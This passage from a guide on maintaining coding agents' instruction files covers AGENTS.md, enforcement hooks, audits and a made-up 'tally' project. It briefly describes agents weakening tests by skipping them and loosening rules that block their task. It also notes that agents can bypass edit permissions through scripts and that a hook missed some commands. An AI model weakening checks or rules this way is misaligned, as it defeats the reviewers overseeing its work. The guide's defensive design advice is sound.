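| CLAUDE.md imports AGENTS.md with `@AGENTS.md` | Little, unless someone adds a conflicting line below the import |
| CLAUDE.md is a symbolic link to AGENTS.md | On Windows, Git may replace the link with a one-line text file |
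| CLAUDE.md contains the sentence "Read AGENTS.md" | Claude receives the rules only if it decides to open the file |
| CLAUDE.md contains a copy | The copies drift apart |

Importing AGENTS.md is the safest choice. Anthropic states that the import won't make Claude Code load the file twice, and the team can add Claude-specific lines below it. Teams can also create copies by accident, because Claude Code's `/import` command appends a one-time copy of another agent's instructions to CLAUDE.md.

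Merging files is already common. Six of the pull requests that dos Santos and colleagues read were meant to combine a project's agent documentation into one file.

Separate files make sense when guidance applies to only one tool or one part of the project. For example, a line about a Claude Code skill does not apply to Codex. Each file should contain only the guidance that differs.

### Moving rules out of the file

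Some rules work better elsewhere, but every new location has its own way of going stale.

| Move | Gain | What can go stale |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting into a formatter that runs before each commit and on each pull request | The same result every time, for people and agents | The formatter's version and settings |
| Forbidden commands into a permission rule or hook | The harness can block the command whatever the model decides | The pattern that recognises the command, or the reason for the ban |
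| Rare procedures into a skill | The full text loads only when an agent uses it | The steps, and the description by which the model decides when to load them |
| Rules for one folder into a path-scoped rule | The rule loads only for matching files | The path pattern |

The best evidence for enforcement comes from *ContextCov*, a program that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into automatic checks. Some checks block a forbidden command before it runs. Others examine the code and tell the agent what to fix. Sharma gave an agent 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks under three conditions and counted a run as compliant if its final change had no detected violations.

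| What the agent had | Runs that complied | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| AGENTS.md and comments from a reviewing model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| AGENTS.md and automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The compliance gain is partly built in, because the third group had already received feedback from the same checks that graded all three groups. The checks also applied some rules incorrectly. People reviewed 384 of the violations that the checks had found in existing code and judged 82.8% to be genuine. The improvement in tasks solved avoids these problems because the projects' own tests measured it, but it is small. Runs with checks took 29% longer on average.

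Enforcement can also block legitimate work. ContextCov deliberately interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers everywhere, even in folders where the author didn't mean it to apply. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's hook against dangerous commands blocked a documentation edit that only quoted one. It also missed `git reset --hard` when another option came between `git` and `reset`. In ordinary use, it still stopped 13 of 19 recursive deletions and all four attempts to force-push, which overwrites the shared history.

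A stale ban does more harm once software enforces it. If PostHog had also blocked `gh pr merge`, an engineer couldn't have told an agent to ignore the old line during the pause. But engineers would have found the cause sooner from the error message, especially if it included the rule and its owner.

Permissions in Claude Code don't bind Codex. A ban that has to hold for every tool belongs in the repository's own settings or in a pull-request check. The new rule on tests in `tally` needs such a check anyway, because a permission that blocked edits to `tests/` would also stop agents from adding tests. This command lists the test files in which a pull request removes or rewrites a line:

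```
git diff --numstat origin/main...HEAD -- tests | awk '$2 > 0'
```

A person then looks at those files. An agent could still weaken a test by adding a line that skips it, so the written rule should stay.

Moving procedures into skills shortens the main file. Dos Santos and colleagues found one pull request that cut an instruction file from 598 lines to 149. But the total amount of text can still grow. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi capped the size of AGENTS.md, the file shrank from 3,543 words to 1,435 within four weeks as rules moved into skills and nested files. All the rule text together still came to 15,122 words at the end, three times what it had been at the start. An audit therefore has to include the skills and nested files.

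A pointer left behind in AGENTS.md should state when to read the other file, since agents may ignore a bare path.

After moving a rule, someone should check that it still works. *I cut my agent's instruction file by 62% and kept every rule* (2026) recommends starting a fresh session, looking at what loaded, and then trying the tasks and forbidden actions that the rules cover. For Claude Code, Anthropic lists `/skills`, `/hooks` and `/permissions` as ways to see what is in effect. A syntax mistake in the header of a path-scoped rule is easy to miss, and it makes Claude Code ignore the header and load the rule in every session.

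### Checks on each pull request and periodic audits

The pull-request checks for `tally` search for old paths, run the formatter in checking mode, run the test command and list altered tests. They take seconds, but they catch only the errors someone has thought of. Each time Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for one kind of stale statement, another kind turned up within one to nine days.

A periodic audit looks for the rest. Claude Code has three commands for this with confusingly similar names.

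| Command | What it examines |
|---|---|
| `/doctor` in a session | The whole setup, including CLAUDE.md text that Claude could work out from the code or that could load on demand |
| `/doctor prompt-audit` in a session | Instruction files, skills and similar text, for missing references, contradictions and advice written for older models |
| `claude doctor` in the terminal | The installation only |

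According to Anthropic, `/doctor` reports its findings and asks for confirmation before changing anything. PostHog shows part of a report that estimates its website's AGENTS.md at 1,780 tokens and suggests trimming 350. A team worried about stale lines would do better to run `prompt-audit`. Anthropic's documentation gives no error rates for `/doctor` or `prompt-audit`.

These commands would be unlikely to catch PostHog's merge-queue line, because the queue's status was a GitHub setting. A person has to check the lines that depend on outside services, contracts or colleagues. PostHog also advises deleting any line if you can't name the failure it prevents, but that is too risky for a line like `tally`'s caching rule.

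Other vendors mostly offer size limits. According to Unblocked, GitHub advises keeping Copilot's instructions under two pages, and Cursor suggests fewer than 500 lines per rule. PostHog writes that most coding agents have a built-in `/doctor` command, but describes only Anthropic's. The small reference checkers released in 2026 work regardless of which agent a team uses.

Nobody knows how often teams should audit their instruction files. Shanto and colleagues say only that the interval should depend on how active the repository is. A monthly audit, as in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, is a reasonable starting point, and a team can lengthen the interval if audits stop finding anything. The audit procedure also needs rechecking, because tool documentation changes. By Soldani's count, Anthropic added 41 pages to the Claude Code documentation and removed 29 between late August and mid-November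 2026.

### Letting agents edit the file

Agents often encounter a wrong line in an instruction file before any person does. In one experiment, agents given a sentence stating which instructions take precedence reported every conflict, so it makes sense to collect their reports. It is harder to decide whether agents should edit the file themselves.

Instruction files already tend to grow, and automating additions without also automating removals is likely to make the problem worse. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a process in which each accepted review comment becomes a permanent rule for later sessions. The team occasionally refines rules but rarely removes them, and the paper treats the accumulation as a benefit.

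An agent could also weaken a rule that blocks its task so that it can finish. Sharma sees value in letting a blocked agent propose a correction, since the rule may be too broad. But the agent's explanation will sound much the same whether the rule is badly written or just inconvenient, so someone who knows the rule's purpose has to judge which it is. How often agents weaken rules this way is unknown.

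Existing review arrangements range from narrow permissions to a full approval process:

- Anthropic lets Claude revise the recipe it records for building and checking an app, but only after the recipe has led a run astray, for example with a command that failed.
- Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's agents could add log entries freely but needed explicit approval to edit a rule, skill or check.
- PostHog asks its setup agent what guidance would have prevented errors, groups the answers, and has other agents reproduce a problem before anyone attempts a fix.

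There seems to be no controlled comparison of these arrangements. Approval alone doesn't stop growth, since the rule text in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository tripled even though changes required approval. An approver should therefore ask which old line a new one could replace.

For `tally`, it would be sensible to treat descriptions and rules differently. An agent that moves a folder can correct the path in the same pull request, where the reviewer can compare the line with the change. An edit to a rule should go in a separate pull request, so that nobody approves a loosened rule along with the code that needed it. A setting in `.claude/settings.json` makes Claude Code ask before editing either file:

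```
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": ["Edit(/AGENTS.md)", "Edit(/CLAUDE.md)"]
  }
}
```

A script that the agent runs might still change the files, so the required review is the stronger safeguard. The request to report wrong lines can go in the pull-request template, where it takes up no space in other sessions. PostHog already uses its template to have agents name the skills they used.

### A full maintenance pass over `tally`

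On 5 December, Ana and Ben go through both files with Chen's help. The times are invented, like the project.

| Line | Before | After | Evidence | Checks | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tally adds up expense files in several currencies. | Unchanged | The program added up files in two currencies correctly | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | Run the tests with `pytest tally/tests`. | Run the tests with `pytest`. | The old command fails, Git shows the move on 12 May, and plain `pytest` finds every test | 3 | 4 |
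| 3 and 7 | Add a new test in tests/ with every change. / Do not edit anything in tests/. | Add a test with every change, but do not change or delete existing tests. If your change makes an existing test wrong, ask before changing the test. | Ana wants new code tested, and Ben wants to stop agents weakening tests | 1 | 25 |
| 4 | Use print() for progress messages. | Use logging for progress messages. | 18 of 20 messages use `logging`, and Ana confirms she had no other reason | 2 | 12 |
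| 5 | Format code with Black before committing. | Moved to a pre-commit hook and a pull-request check | `black --check .` passes, and the team agrees on Black | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | Never cache exchange rates between runs. | Unchanged, with a reason comment | Chen, the April commit and the bug reports give no reason, and nobody has read the contract | 3 | 15 |
| 8 | Write clean, readable code. | Deleted | Ana had no particular failure in mind | 1 | 1 |
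| CLAUDE.md | Format code with YAPF before committing. | Deleted | The repository has no YAPF settings | 1 | 2 |

The pass takes 14 checks and 72 minutes, and more than a third of the time goes on the conversation about tests. Converting the two `print()` calls from September is part of the 12 minutes for line 4. The hook formats only the files in each commit, which also removes the risk that an agent reformats all of `tests/`. CLAUDE.md keeps its import, and AGENTS.md now reads as follows, with the comment shortened here:

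```
tally adds up expense files in several currencies.
Run the tests with `pytest`.
Use logging for progress messages.
Add a test with every change, but do not change or delete existing tests.
If your change makes an existing test wrong, ask before changing the test.

<!-- Chen, 22 April 2026. Reason unknown. Check the supplier's contract. -->

Never cache exchange rates between runs.
```

Ana then starts a fresh session in Claude Code and another in Codex to confirm that both receive the new text. She gives each agent three small tasks: add a currency, report skipped files, and round totals to whole euros. The agent should write a new test for the first task and use a `logging` call for the second. On the third, it should stop and ask about the test that expects cents. The two sessions and six runs take another 18 minutes. So few runs would reveal only a serious problem, such as a rule that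 never loads.

Setting up CODEOWNERS and the pull-request checks takes 25 minutes and doesn't have to be repeated in later passes. Nobody has read the contract yet, so Ana asks the person who manages it whether the supplier allows customers to store rates. She also puts a reminder in the team's calendar for 19 December.
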